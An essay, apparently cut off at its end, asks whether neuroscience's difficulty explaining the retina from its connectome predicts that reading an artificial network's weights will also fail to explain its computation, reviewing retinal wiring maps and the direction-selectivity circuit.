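# Retinal connectomes and artificial network weights: does the retina's lesson about wiring and function transfer?

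## The argument from the retina to artificial networks

The retina is the thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into electrical signals for the brain. Since the early 2010s, neuroscientists have used electron microscopes to trace all the neurons in small blocks of retina, producing maps of which neurons connect to which, called connectomes. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and language models, also have connections, and anyone with a copy of the network can read all of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

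People in both fields compare retinal connectomes with artificial network weights, but they disagree about what the comparison implies. Some argue that the retina's connectome did not show what the retina computes, and that reading a network's weights will likewise fail to show what the network computes. Others reply that the weights contain the information the connectome left out.

### The retina

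*New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* (Sawant, Saha and colleagues, 2023) reviews the retina's circuit, which is made up of five classes of neuron. Photoreceptors detect light. Rods work in dim light, while cones work in bright light and support colour vision. Bipolar cells carry the signal from photoreceptors to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. This main path runs one way, towards the brain, though rod signals pass through an amacrine cell before they reach a ganglion cell. Horizontal and amacrine cells work sideways across the path. Horizontal cells adjust signals among photoreceptors and bipolar cells, amacrine cells adjust signals among bipolar and ganglion cells, and both also send signals back against the main direction.

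A synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, has a sign, meaning that it either excites or inhibits its target. The Caltech biologist Markus Meister (2025) writes in *The Standard Model of the Retina* that photoreceptors excite some bipolar cells and inhibit others, bipolar cells excite ganglion and amacrine cells, and amacrine cells inhibit nearly everything they contact. Exceptions to these rules are so rare that the discovery of one came as a great surprise. The five cell classes contain about 100 types, or up to 140 by recent estimates, and about 40 of these are types of ganglion cell. About 100 million photoreceptors feed about one million ganglion cells.

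The retina is also unusually easy to test. Its input and output are clear, and most of its function survives in a dish outside the eye. Experimenters can then project any pattern of light onto the photoreceptors and record how the ganglion cells respond. If a wiring diagram were enough to reveal the function of any part of a mammal's nervous system, the retina would be a good candidate.

### A trained network

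An artificial network consists of units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function such as a threshold:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, θ the threshold and f the simple function. The result is the unit's activation on that input, which becomes an input to further units. A positive weight raises the sum, as an excitatory synapse would, and a negative weight lowers it. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds in small steps until the network's outputs suit the task. A language model takes in numbers that represent pieces of words and outputs scores for the candidates for the next piece. Full access to a network means being able to read and change every weight and activation and to run the network on any input.

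The comparison with the retina is more than a figure of speech. In its simplest form Meister's model of a ganglion cell's response reads

G = Σ wᵢ N(Bᵢ)

where Bᵢ is the light pattern as bipolar cell i filters it, N is a function that passes strong signals and cuts off weak or negative ones, and wᵢ is the weight of that bipolar cell's contribution. This is a small artificial network with one layer of units between input and output.

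### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Neuroscientists have mapped the retina's wiring densely, tracing all the neurons in a volume of tissue and not a chosen few.
2. The retina's function stayed largely open all the same.
3. Weights are to a network what a connectome is to the retina.
4. So reading all of a network's weights will leave its function open too.

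*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint, makes a closely related argument with other examples, including the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the worm's complete connectome since 1986 but still cannot fully explain how the animal converts sensation into behaviour. The preprint extends the lesson to current AI research, which it criticises for mapping correlations onto systems in the same way.

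Premise 1 is true of small pieces of retina. In August 2013, a team from MIT and the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research published a reconstruction of about 950 neurons in mouse retina. The Scientist's *Scientists Make Retina Wiring Diagram* presented it as a complete diagram of a small piece of the retina. In a review of retinal connectomes, Sigulinsky, Pfeiffer and Jones (2024) wrote that the field still lacked a complete wiring diagram of the retina's networks.

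Specialists disagree about premise 2. Meister thinks retinal science has reached "a remarkable state of completion". He describes three reviewers who each found a newly reported phenomenon exciting, then independently explained how the existing model already accounted for it. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, find that understanding is "still limited" when the stimuli are natural scenes rather than spots and bars. Much of this disagreement arises because "function" has at least three senses here.

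In the first sense, function means the retina's responses to inputs, that is, which ganglion cells fire, and when, for a given pattern of light. Meister's goal for the standard model is to predict these responses, and it does so well for many laboratory stimuli. Simple versions of the model fail for many cells on natural scenes, and Virgili and Marre report that deep artificial networks now predict the responses best.

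The second sense is the procedure that produces the responses. A model can reproduce the responses using the wrong procedure, as in a case that Virgili and Marre describe. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells respond to the missing flash. In 2019, researchers trained a deep network that reproduced this behaviour, analysed it, and proposed that the response arises where bipolar cells with different timing converge on one ganglion cell. Work published in 2024 indicated that the key component was instead an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

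Function can also mean a role in behaviour, and Meister himself considers the retina unfinished in this sense. The role of one type of mouse ganglion cell seems clear. It responds to slow movement of the whole image, and its fibres run to brain areas that help steady the eyes. The role of the cells that respond to a dark, expanding shape is less clear. A mouse flees from such a shape as it would from a diving bird, but the same cells also respond to objects that merely flash on, which the mouse does not flee. The escape reaction probably depends on several retinal signals that the brain combines.

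So "largely open" is too strong for the first sense, arguable for the second and fair for the third. The argument can still work, because it needs only the weaker premise that the wiring *by itself* was not enough to work out function. Meister's account of how the field succeeded supports this premise. The conditions he lists as helpful include access for electrodes and drugs and the ability to stimulate the whole input layer with light, none of which a wiring diagram provides.

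Premise 3 has support from people who study networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) describe networks as features joined by weights into circuits, where a feature is a property of the input or the task that a network represents. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, likens this research programme to connectomics. In a December 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Adam Marblestone, whose organisation funds brain mapping, that seeing the weights is the counterpart of having a connectome.

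### Olah's reply, and the answer to it

The usual objection to premise 3 predates these recent versions of the argument. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published it in March 2021 in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. He wrote the note as a list of things that made his job easier than a neuroscientist's, not as a rebuttal, and he disclaimed any real knowledge of neuroscience.

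Two items on the list bear directly on the premise. The first is that a connectome shows which neurons are connected but not whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly, whereas an artificial network's weights can be read directly. The second is that a researcher can record the responses of all units in an artificial network to as many inputs as she likes, without noise or fatigue, and find the same units unchanged later. Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) had made the first point a month earlier in *Visualizing Weights*, writing that a connectome shows neuroscientists only "which weights are non-zero". This somewhat overstates the gap for the retina, because Meister's rules give the sign of most connections, though not their strength, once the classes of the two cells are known.

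Olah's other advantages concern convenience and experimental control:

- Many units share the same weights. In the image classifier InceptionV1 this leaves about 1,000 distinct units in early vision, where the first visual area of the human brain has some 150 million neurons.
- A researcher can build an input from random noise that drives a chosen unit as hard as possible, and so learn what the unit responds to.
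- She can silence units, set them to any value or rewrite single weights.
- Everyone can study the identical network, so that a unit that one group identifies as a car detector is a car detector for every other group.

Weight sharing has a parallel in the retina, where ganglion cells of one type follow roughly the same rules at every position. The rest has no equivalent in living tissue. *Interpreting biological vs. artificial neural networks*, another short note, adds that an artificial network consists entirely of its wiring, while neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

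Olah concluded from this that "in principle we have everything we need" to understand a network by reasoning from its weights. A common reply is that researchers have had everything they need for years and still cannot explain the models. *Impossibility of neuroscience and illusion of resolution* (2026), a blog post, says that AI researchers can observe their models with perfect resolution in space and time but that the models are still a black box, and asks why anyone expects finer brain scans to do better. Patel made the same point in the interview, saying that the weight matrices are available but people can read only very basic things from them. Marblestone answered that one can instead describe a model by its design and training. *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) had already noted that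 people often call networks black boxes despite having full access to their parts.

Calling artificial networks black boxes goes too far. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) credits interpretability researchers with helping to explain how language models represent concepts and carry out some simple tasks. But the main complaint still holds. Voss and colleagues, who praised access to the weights, conceded in the same article that although they could easily observe every weight and activation, working out what the values represent was hard.

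### Underdetermined and unexplained

Olah's reply and the answer to it are compatible because they concern different failures. A function is *underdetermined* when the available data fit several different functions. It is *unexplained* when the data fix it completely but nobody can describe it in terms a person can use. More measurement can resolve the first failure but not the second, because every relevant number is already known.

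A single unit with two inputs shows the difference. Each input, x₁ and x₂, is 0 or 1, and the unit fires (outputs 1) when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold. Here are three settings of the weights and threshold, with the output for each of the four possible input pairs.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Threshold | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x₁ AND x₂ |
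| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₁ OR x₂ |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₁ and not x₂ |

Every row has the same wiring diagram, with two lines running into one unit, so the diagram alone does not determine which function the unit computes. Adding the signs of the connections distinguishes the last row, where one input inhibits, but AND and OR still look the same. Adding exact strengths does not separate them either, because both have weights of 1 and differ only in their thresholds. In an artificial network, the threshold is another number in the file, so the file determines the function. In a neuron, the nearest equivalent is a property of the cell, so a list of its connections does not include it.

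The retina has a similar case in the X-cells and Y-cells of the cat, two types of ganglion cell. X-cells behave as if they add up the light in their receptive field, the patch of the image to which they respond. Y-cells fire whenever the light within the patch moves around, even if the total stays the same. In Meister's model, the same diagram describes both types, which differ in N, the output function of the bipolar cells. When N is nearly linear, increases in some bipolar cells' signals cancel decreases in others, so the ganglion cell responds only to the total. When N cuts off negative signals, only the increases reach the ganglion cell, and it fires.

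Inferring weights from responses is less secure than inferring responses from weights, since weights of (2, 2) with a threshold of 3 also give AND. Full access therefore fixes function in the first sense, the responses, and reveals every arithmetical step that produces them. But the steps are not yet an account of the procedure that a person could follow. The two-input unit is easy because its table has four rows and there is a short word for each pattern. A unit with 100 such inputs has a table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰. Its weights and threshold still determine every row, but there may be no short word for the pattern. Virgili and Marre raise this worry about the deep networks that predict retinal responses, because a simple description of what a cell selects for is not guaranteed to exist.

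The preprint *The Giant Hippocampus* concludes from two examples, the worm and a 1970s microprocessor called the MOS 6502, that connectivity does not reveal computation. The examples differ in how much information was available. The worm's map lacks information that the worm's behaviour depends on, whereas Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had a complete simulation of the chip that ran exactly as the real one does. As the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* recounts, they applied neuroscientists' standard methods to the simulation, such as disabling single transistors and correlating the activity of others with the output, but the methods did not recover how the chip works. Engineers could already explain the 6502 because people had designed it, so the failure lay with the methods. A language model to which researchers have full access resembles the chip more than the worm, except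 that no engineer designed the computations in its weights.

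## What a retinal connectome records and what it omits

According to premise 1, neuroscientists have mapped the retina's wiring densely. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a map. Sigulinsky and colleagues note that some people call any block of finely imaged neural tissue a connectome, but that the term strictly means the complete graph of a network's connections. Researchers have produced several retinal connectomes in the loose sense, but none that is complete. Sigulinsky and colleagues write that nobody can yet list all the places where current injected at a single rod synapse would end up.

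What a retinal connectome records and omits depends mostly on how researchers make it. They fix a piece of retina, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into thousands of slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and follow each neuron's branches from one image to the next. The stain and the resolution determine which structures are visible. Researchers made different choices for four maps published between 2011 and 2026, so the maps have different gaps.

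### The 2013 mouse map: contacts in place of synapses

*Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina*, by Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues, describes the mouse reconstruction that made the news in August 2013. The inner plexiform layer is where bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells connect. The team reconstructed a patch measuring 114 by 80 micrometres, about as wide as a human hair. They estimated that labelling the whole volume by hand would cost about $10 million. Instead, more than 224 students spent over 20,000 hours tracing the branches as bare skeletons, and software filled in the surrounding volume. Of the 950 neurons, 496 were bipolar cells, 407 were amacrine cells and 47 were ganglion cells. The team excluded 110 neurons that were one of a kind or had no plausible shape, and the software found 579,724 contacts among the other 840.

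A contact is a place where two neurons touch, and it may or may not be a synapse. Microscopists recognise a synapse by its internal parts, chiefly the vesicles that hold the transmitter (the chemical that carries the signal) and a thickening of the membrane. The 2013 team chose a stain that darkens cells' outer membranes because it makes thin branches much easier to follow. The stain did not bring out the internal parts, so the images do not show which contacts are synapses. The software detected the contacts themselves reliably, missing none of 16 that people had found by eye, and only one of 20 that it reported was false.

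To estimate that, Helmstaedter and colleagues used another block of mouse retina, whose stain did show vesicles and thickenings. They measured 30 synapses and 63 incidental contacts, and found that the synapses tended to be larger. They used these sizes to calculate how likely a contact of a given area is to be a synapse, then simulated each pairing of a cone bipolar cell with a ganglion cell 1,000 times. A pair whose contacts totalled 0.08 square micrometres had a 50% chance of sharing at least one synapse, rising to 95% at 1 square micrometre.

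The worked example covers 38 bipolar cells from one group and three ganglion cells of a type called W3a, which probably detects small moving objects. The software found 1,358 contacts between the bipolar and ganglion cells. The simulation estimated that between 278 and 705 of these were synapses, with a median of 483, or an average of 161 per ganglion cell. So about a third of the contacts are probably synapses, but the upper estimate is about two and a half times the lower one. This is good evidence that the two types are connected, but it leaves the number of synapses uncertain. If two individual cells barely touch, we can only guess whether they are connected at all.

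The paper also states that it gives contact areas, "not synaptic strength", and that the images usually don't show which way a signal would travel. Ganglion cells are a partial exception, because they send their output to the brain and so are presumably on the receiving end of any synapse in this layer. Bipolar and amacrine cells often signal to each other in both directions, so the direction can't be inferred from cell type in the same way. The block is also small enough that its edges cut off branches of every ganglion cell and many amacrine cells, so the map does not contain the full set of inputs to any ganglion cell.

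### The rabbit map: synapses in view, few cells traced

*Exploring the retinal connectome* (Anderson, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes RC1, a map of a column of rabbit retina a quarter of a millimetre across. The tissue was imaged at about 2 nanometres per pixel, more than seven times as fine as the 2013 mouse images, in which synapses were not visible. In RC1 they are visible, and the side that holds the vesicles shows each synapse's direction. The work was slow. Capturing 350,000 images took five months, and people then annotated them by hand. Although the tissue was densely imaged, the tracing was still sparse when the paper came out, unlike the dense tracing in the 2013 map. The team had reconstructed the main axons of just over 100 bipolar cells, and only four cells of the amacrine type they had studied most were nearly complete.

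Anderson and colleagues found that neurons touched without forming a synapse far more often than they touched and formed one. They had expected neurons lying side by side to form a synapse somewhere along their contact, in which case coarser images would have been good enough. In one case, a cone bipolar cell lay against a ganglion cell along a stretch at least 2.2 micrometres long and about 1 micrometre deep. It formed a synapse onto a tiny amacrine branch there but none onto the ganglion cell.

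If the two membranes touched over that whole stretch, the contact covered about 2 square micrometres, twice the area at which the 2013 calibration gives a 95% chance of a synapse. A single rabbit example does not refute a probability measured in mice, and a 95% chance allows for exceptions. A more serious problem is that some exceptions are systematic. In RC1, rod bipolar cells press directly against many ganglion cells but never form synapses onto them. This rule depends on cell type, so contact area cannot reveal it. Helmstaedter and colleagues avoided this error by calculating their probabilities only for cone bipolar cells and ganglion cells, but as a result the calibration provides little information about the other contacts in their map.

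RC1 also holds some information about activity. Before removing the eye, the team injected a marker that enters neurons through open channels and showed the rabbit flickering light for 90 minutes. The marker's build-up implied that currents in OFF bipolar cells, which respond when light dims, were about 2.8 times those in the main group of ON cone bipolar cells, which respond when it brightens. This measures function, but only as one total per cell over the 90 minutes.

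### The human fovea: a draft with weaker inhibition

By the 2020s, software could both trace cells and find synapses. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* (Kim, Packer and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the eye of a 52-year-old organ donor. The fovea is the small pit in the retina that people use for reading and other fine vision. In a block 180 micrometres high and wide and about 150 deep, the team identified 3,008 cells and about 368,000 synapses. Roughly 600 of the cells were glia, supporting cells that are not neurons.

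The software identified ribbon synapses more accurately than conventional ones. Photoreceptors and bipolar cells release their transmitter beside a dense plate called a ribbon, which stands out in the images. When Kim and colleagues checked the ribbon synapses of six bipolar cells by hand, 89% of the partners the software had assigned were correct, and it had found 94% of the true ones. Amacrine cells form conventional synapses, which have no ribbon and are mostly inhibitory. For the two amacrine cells they checked, accuracy was 76%, mainly because the software reported synapses that were not there. Both checks were small, but they suggest that the draft is less reliable for inhibition. Many of the retina's more elaborate computations, including direction selectivity, depend on inhibition from amacrine cells.

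*Approaching a connectome of the human foveal retina*, by Kim, Packer and colleagues, describes its result in the version published in 2026 as a "working-draft" and notes that the connections of most cell types remain unexplored. The University of Washington's press release, *Map reveals wiring in the human eye for best vision*, goes further and announces the first "complete cell-type census and connectivity matrix" of a structure in the human central nervous system. The paper's wording is the better guide, because the block covers only part of the fovea, which is barely a millimetre wide, and proofreading continues.

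### Eyewire II: a large map, still in progress

*Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June, describes the largest retinal map so far, covering nearly one square millimetre of mouse retina. The largest earlier maps covered at most about 0.1 square millimetres, which the preprint puts at around 0.6% of the mouse's retina, so the new map covers perhaps 6%. It is the first to contain whole ganglion cells of even the largest types. Its stain shows synapses, so researchers don't have to infer connections from contact area.

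The volume contains an estimated 100,000 bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells, and people had proofread about a quarter of them when the preprint appeared. They had covered 90% of the expected ganglion cells, 29% of the amacrine cells and 16% of the bipolar cells. The low figure for bipolar cells matters less because the typical bipolar cell needed no corrections. The bigger gap is in the synapses. Software had located about 6.5 million ribbons, but it could not yet detect the cells on the receiving side, and detection of conventional synapses was still in progress. For most of the volume, the map therefore showed the sending side of the excitatory connections and little of the inhibition. Hand annotation of a small patch, 14 by 20 micrometres across, did recover the known partners of nine rod bipolar cells. Most of the outer layer, where photoreceptors pass their signals on, had not yet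 been imaged.

Eyewire II also includes recordings of how 377 cells responded to flickering light, moving bars and films of natural scenes. Ströh and colleagues made these recordings before fixing the tissue, using a dye that tracks calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They recorded from five neighbouring fields in turn, and some cell types responded differently from one field to the next. ON starburst amacrine cells, which are central to direction selectivity, were among the most affected. In the first field, these cells responded to a step of light after a delay. In the next three they became increasingly suppressed, and in the fifth, recorded after a longer pause, they recovered.

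The likely cause is light adaptation. The fields lay so close together that stimuli meant for one also fell on the others, so cells in the later fields had already been exposed to a good deal of light. This explanation is tentative, but it fits the team's estimate of how much recent light each field had received. If it is right, cells of one type in one piece of tissue responded differently to the same stimulus because of the light they had received in the previous few minutes. The electron microscope images, which the team made after the recordings, contain nothing that would predict the difference.

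None of the four maps is a complete wiring diagram of a mammalian retina, and the two from 2026 leave that goal for the future. Premise 1 therefore holds for the tracing of cells in small blocks but not for their synapses. Scientists do not yet have the wiring for most retinal circuits, which weakens the argument from the retina in a way its supporters rarely mention.

### Why an image of the wiring does not show its sign

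A finished map would still lack the signs of its connections. The clearest example is at the retina's first synapse. Cones release the transmitter glutamate steadily in the dark and release less of it when light strikes them. The same cone passes glutamate to both ON and OFF bipolar cells, and the effect depends on the receptor, the molecule on the receiving cell that binds the transmitter:

- OFF bipolar cells have AMPA or kainate receptors. Glutamate opens these channels and excites the cell, so the cell is active in the dark and falls quiet when light reduces the supply.
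- ON bipolar cells have a receptor called mGluR6. Glutamate binding to it starts a chain of reactions that closes channels and inhibits the cell. When light reduces the glutamate, the inhibition lifts and the cell becomes active.

A map of who connects to whom shows the same kind of line for both, and the electron microscope images do not identify receptors.

Chemical labels help but do not solve the problem. Anderson and colleagues stained about every thirtieth slice of RC1 for small molecules, including GABA and glycine, the transmitters that most amacrine cells use to inhibit their targets. In the fruit fly, the FlyWire project has assigned a main transmitter to most neurons in its whole-brain map. But a cone would be labeled "glutamate", the transmitter it uses at its connections to both kinds of bipolar cell.

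In practice, anatomists assign the sign from a cell's shape. Earlier recordings had shown that OFF bipolar cells end in the outer part of the inner plexiform layer and ON cells in the inner part, so an anatomist who can see where a cell ends can usually tell which kind it is. This works well, and it is one reason Anderson and colleagues could call cells ON or OFF. But they found that ON cone bipolar cells also make small ribbon synapses along their axons as they pass through the OFF zone, and anyone who judged those synapses by depth alone would get the sign wrong. Anatomists also know the signs in a retinal map because other people had already used electrodes to record from cells of the same types.

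### Gap junctions

Some neurons are joined directly by gap junctions, clusters of channels that connect the insides of two cells and let current flow between them without a transmitter. Gap junctions are small and have no vesicles, and in RC1 they appear as dark bands where two membranes seem to fuse. Anderson and colleagues re-imaged the candidate junctions at higher resolution and confirmed every one.

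Gap junctions are a substantial part of the wiring. The four nearly complete amacrine cells in RC1, all of a type called AII, averaged 76 gap junctions each, along with 275 incoming synapses and 70 outgoing ones. Sigulinsky and colleagues later mapped the gap junctions between AII cells and ON cone bipolar cells in the same rabbit tissue. According to their abstract, gap junctions make up between 5% and 25% of the synaptic contacts on the axons of ON cone bipolar cells, depending on the class.

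Rod signals reach the ganglion cells through the AII amacrine cell, so this cell matters for seeing in dim light. It receives the signals from rod bipolar cells, then inhibits OFF cone bipolar cells through ordinary synapses that release glycine and excites ON cone bipolar cells through gap junctions. A map that missed the gap junctions would show how rod signals reach the OFF pathway but omit their main route into the ON pathway.

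The 2013 mouse map contains both routes in the sense that the AII cells touch both sets of partners, sharing 6.4% of their contact area with one OFF type and 2.0% with one ON type. The images don't show that the ON contacts are electrical, and on area alone they look less important. Eyewire II does not show gap junctions either, because its preparation and resolution were not suited to them. Ströh and colleagues suggest searching for likely gap junctions where cells already known to be coupled touch without any sign of a synapse. In the human fovea, Kim and colleagues inspected the contacts between cones by hand and identified 1,141 with gap junctions. Blue-sensitive cones were coupled to the other cones, which is rare or absent in monkeys. The effect on colour vision is unknown, and the preprint leaves the question to biophysical modelling.

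Locating a gap junction does not give its strength. Physiologists need electrodes in both cells to measure the strength, which they express as a coupling coefficient, the voltage change in one cell divided by the change in its neighbour that caused it. The strength also varies, and Trenholm and Awatramani's *Myriad Roles for Gap Junctions in Retinal Circuits* reviews how changes in coupling alter the size of a cell's receptive field. Two retinas with identical gap junctions could therefore pool light over different areas.

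### What the maps delivered

A retinal connectome is most reliable when it shows that two cells are not connected. Cells that never touch have no synapse between them, and the membrane stain used in 2013 showed contact as well as any other stain. Helmstaedter and colleagues found pairs of cell types whose branches intermingle extensively but never touch. This contradicts Peters' rule, the assumption neuroscientists had often made that neurons with intermingled branches will connect. It also rules out theories that need a direct connection between such types, even without recordings of the cells' activity.

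The maps have also improved the catalogue of retinal cell types. The 2013 team found seven bipolar cells of an unknown type, which they called XBC, that large genetic screens had missed. They also split a known bipolar type by its contacts, after finding that 22 of its cells made more contact with one ganglion cell type than another. These 22 were spaced evenly across the retina, as cells of a single type usually are. Eyewire II recovered all 15 known bipolar types from the shapes of their axon endings. In the human fovea, three types of ganglion cell account for over 95% of the total, whereas a mouse has about 40 types. But finding a type does not reveal its function. The 2013 team could only speculate that the XBC helps the retina adjust to overall brightness.

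Finally, researchers can use the maps to make predictions that experiments could test. In the 2013 data, starburst amacrine cells account for about 21% of the contact area of the known direction-selective ganglion cell. The figure was about 13% for another ganglion cell, which matched no known mouse type, and the team predicted that this cell also responds to motion. In the human fovea, the most common horizontal cells receive substantial input from blue-sensitive cones, whereas in monkeys they have little contact with those cones. Kim and colleagues therefore predict a small blue component in the cells further along the pathway. These are good predictions, but they rely on physiological evidence from outside the maps. The team could predict a response to motion from the wiring only because earlier recordings had shown what starburst cells do.

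### A synapse and an artificial weight, item by item

The table compares what the four maps record about a connection with what someone who has full access to an artificial network can read about a weight.

| Property | Retinal maps | Artificial weight |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Ruled out where cells do not touch. Estimated from contact area in the 2013 map; visible in the others, with some detection errors. Gap junctions visible in RC1 and between cones in the fovea | Any value other than zero |
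| Direction | Mostly missing in the 2013 map; elsewhere visible from vesicles or ribbons | Fixed by the network's design |
| Sign | Inferred from cell type and earlier recordings | Plus or minus |
| Strength | Rough stand-ins: contact area, number and size of ribbons | The size of the number |
| Timing | Not recorded | Fixed by the order of calculation |
| State-dependence | Not recorded in the wiring | The weight stays the same from input to input |

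Contact area and ribbon count, the stand-ins for synaptic strength, carry some information. In the 2013 map, the share of each ON starburst cell's contact area that came from one group of bipolar cells varied by only about 16% from cell to cell, although individual pairs varied widely. Contact area therefore probably doesn't just reflect how the cells happen to be packed together. Ströh and colleagues found that some closely related bipolar types differ clearly in their number of ribbons, and suggest that this may reflect how strongly each type amplifies its signal. They also link the large ribbons of rod bipolar cells to how those cells release transmitter over time. These hypotheses are reasonable, but converting a ribbon count into a strength or a delay still requires a recording.

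The effective connections in a language model can also change with conditions, much as the coupling between two retinal cells can. A mechanism called attention calculates afresh for each input how much each position in the text draws on every other position, so the effective connection between two words depends on context. The rule for this change is in the model's weights, and anyone with full access can calculate the result exactly, whereas the retina's rule is in receptors, channels and chemical signals that the maps leave out.

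A retinal connectome has one advantage over a weight matrix, which is that an anatomist can rule out most possible connections because the cells never touch. In many layers of an artificial network, every unit has a weight from every unit in the previous layer, and training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. Someone reading the weight matrix can therefore rule out almost no connections, and has to work out which of thousands of small, exactly known weights make a difference.

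## Direction selectivity: what the wiring settled and what took physiology

According to premise 2, the retina's function remained largely unexplained even after neuroscientists had mapped its wiring. Direction selectivity is the best test of this claim in the retina because the circuit uses only a few cell types, physiologists have recorded from them for decades, and several teams have traced the connections specifically to learn how the circuit works.

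A direction-selective ganglion cell responds strongly to motion in its preferred direction and weakly to motion in the opposite, or null, direction. Barlow, Hill and Levick described such cells in the rabbit in 1964, so electrode recordings had shown their function in the first sense, the response, long before anyone had a connectome. The most studied kind responds to both bright and dark edges and comes in four groups, each with its own preferred direction. Photoreceptors respond the same way to motion in either direction, so the selectivity must arise somewhere between them and the ganglion cells.

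In 1965 Barlow and Levick proposed that inhibition cancels the ganglion cell's response to null-direction motion. Most of that inhibition comes from starburst amacrine cells, whose branches, or dendrites, radiate from the cell body in all directions. A starburst cell has no axon. It receives signals along its dendrites and releases transmitters from swellings near their tips. Unusually, it releases both GABA, which inhibits, and acetylcholine, which excites. In 2002 Euler, Detwiler and Denk found that each dendrite responds more strongly to motion from the cell body toward its tip than to motion the other way. Because the dendrites point in all directions, the cell as a whole has no preferred direction.

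An explanation therefore has to cover both how starburst dendrites make a ganglion cell direction-selective and how the dendrites themselves become selective. Wiring explains far more about the first than the second.

### From the starburst dendrite to the ganglion cell

By 2011, physiologists had put electrodes into pairs of cells and found that a starburst cell inhibits a ganglion cell more strongly if the starburst cell is on the null side, the side from which null-direction motion arrives. They could not tell whether null-side cells made more synapses or stronger ones, and light microscopy had produced contradictory results.

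Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, settled this by counting synapses. A ganglion cell's shape does not reveal its preferred direction, so they had to record the cells' activity before studying the anatomy. They loaded a mouse retina with a calcium dye, moved bright bars across it in eight directions and recorded from 634 cells, of which 25 were direction-selective ganglion cells of the kind they wanted. They then fixed the tissue, imaged it with an electron microscope and found the same cells again, using blood vessels as landmarks.

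They traced six of the ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells, then inspected all 9,260 places where the two cell types came within 1.5 micrometres of each other. At 831 of these, a starburst swelling wrapped around a ganglion cell dendrite, and they counted these as synapses. The stain hid the vesicles, so they checked this criterion in a second retina with a conventional stain. There, all 43 contacts of this shape had the internal parts of a synapse, and the incidental contacts had none.

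Starburst cells on the null side made 524 of the synapses, cells on the preferred side made 41, and cells in between made the rest. The direction of the dendrite seemed to matter more than the position of the cell body. Among starburst cells off to one side, the dendrites that formed synapses ran about 24 degrees closer to the null direction than a straight line between the starburst and ganglion cell bodies. One starburst cell can therefore inhibit ganglion cells with different preferred directions, each mainly through the dendrites that point in that ganglion cell's null direction.

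Together with the 2002 finding, this explains the inhibition. The dendrites that contact the ganglion cell release the most GABA when an object moves in the null direction, because that motion runs outward along them. They release little when it moves in the preferred direction, which runs inward.

The count was also evidence against a rival family of models, in which starburst cells excite the ganglion cell with acetylcholine during preferred-direction motion. If that excitation travels through ordinary synapses, it requires many synapses from dendrites that point in the preferred direction, but Briggman and colleagues found very few. They left open the possibility that acetylcholine spreads through the fluid between cells, which a map of synapses would not show.

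The researchers relied on physiology for the sign of the synapses. They presumed that the synapses release GABA because paired recordings had shown inhibition and because drugs that block GABA abolish the ganglion cells' selectivity. Without those earlier experiments, the 831 asymmetric synapses would have fitted two opposite accounts of the circuit, because the cells that form them release both an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter.

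### Why a starburst dendrite prefers outward motion

If starburst dendrites responded equally to motion in both directions, the ganglion cell would receive strong inhibition whichever way the object moved, despite the asymmetric wiring. So most of what remained to be explained was why the dendrites respond more strongly to one direction.

Researchers had proposed several explanations for why the dendrite responds more strongly to outward motion, including its own electrical properties and inhibition between neighbouring starburst cells. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) suggested another, based on the bipolar cells that excite the dendrite. Under this space-time wiring hypothesis, slower bipolar types connect near the cell body and faster types connect further out. An object moving outward reaches the slow inputs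 first and the fast inputs later, so their signals arrive together and add up. When the object moves inward, the fast signal arrives first and has faded before the slow one begins.

To test the idea, they returned to the block of retina that Briggman and colleagues had imaged. Software and volunteers playing an online game called EyeWire reconstructed 79 OFF starburst cells and the axons of 195 OFF bipolar cells. Because of the stain, the team had to use contact area as a proxy for synapses. By that measure, bipolar cells of type BC2 made more contact with the dendrite near the starburst cell body, and those of type BC3a made more contact further out. Other laboratories had already found that BC2 cells respond 50 to 100 milliseconds later than BC3a cells, and that their response to a step of light is sustained, while that of BC3a cells is transient.

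The model that Kim and colleagues built from these results shows what came from the wiring and what did not. It treats the dendrite as a filter that weights light according to its position x along the dendrite and the time t since it appeared:

W(x, t) = Uₛ(x)vₛ(t) + Uₜ(x)vₜ(t)

Uₛ(x) and Uₜ(x) describe how much sustained (BC2) and transient (BC3a) input the dendrite receives at each position, and vₛ(t) and vₜ(t) describe how each type's response changes over time. The contact map supplies only Uₛ(x) and Uₜ(x).

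The team also argued against an older explanation, in which the delay comes from the time a signal takes to travel along the dendrite. If that were the only delay, the voltage at the cell body would favour inward motion, but electrodes there show a preference for outward motion. This evidence again came from a recording, not the wiring, and it counts only against the simplest form of the explanation, because a version with active channels in the dendrite might still fit the recording.

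### The same wiring with different timing

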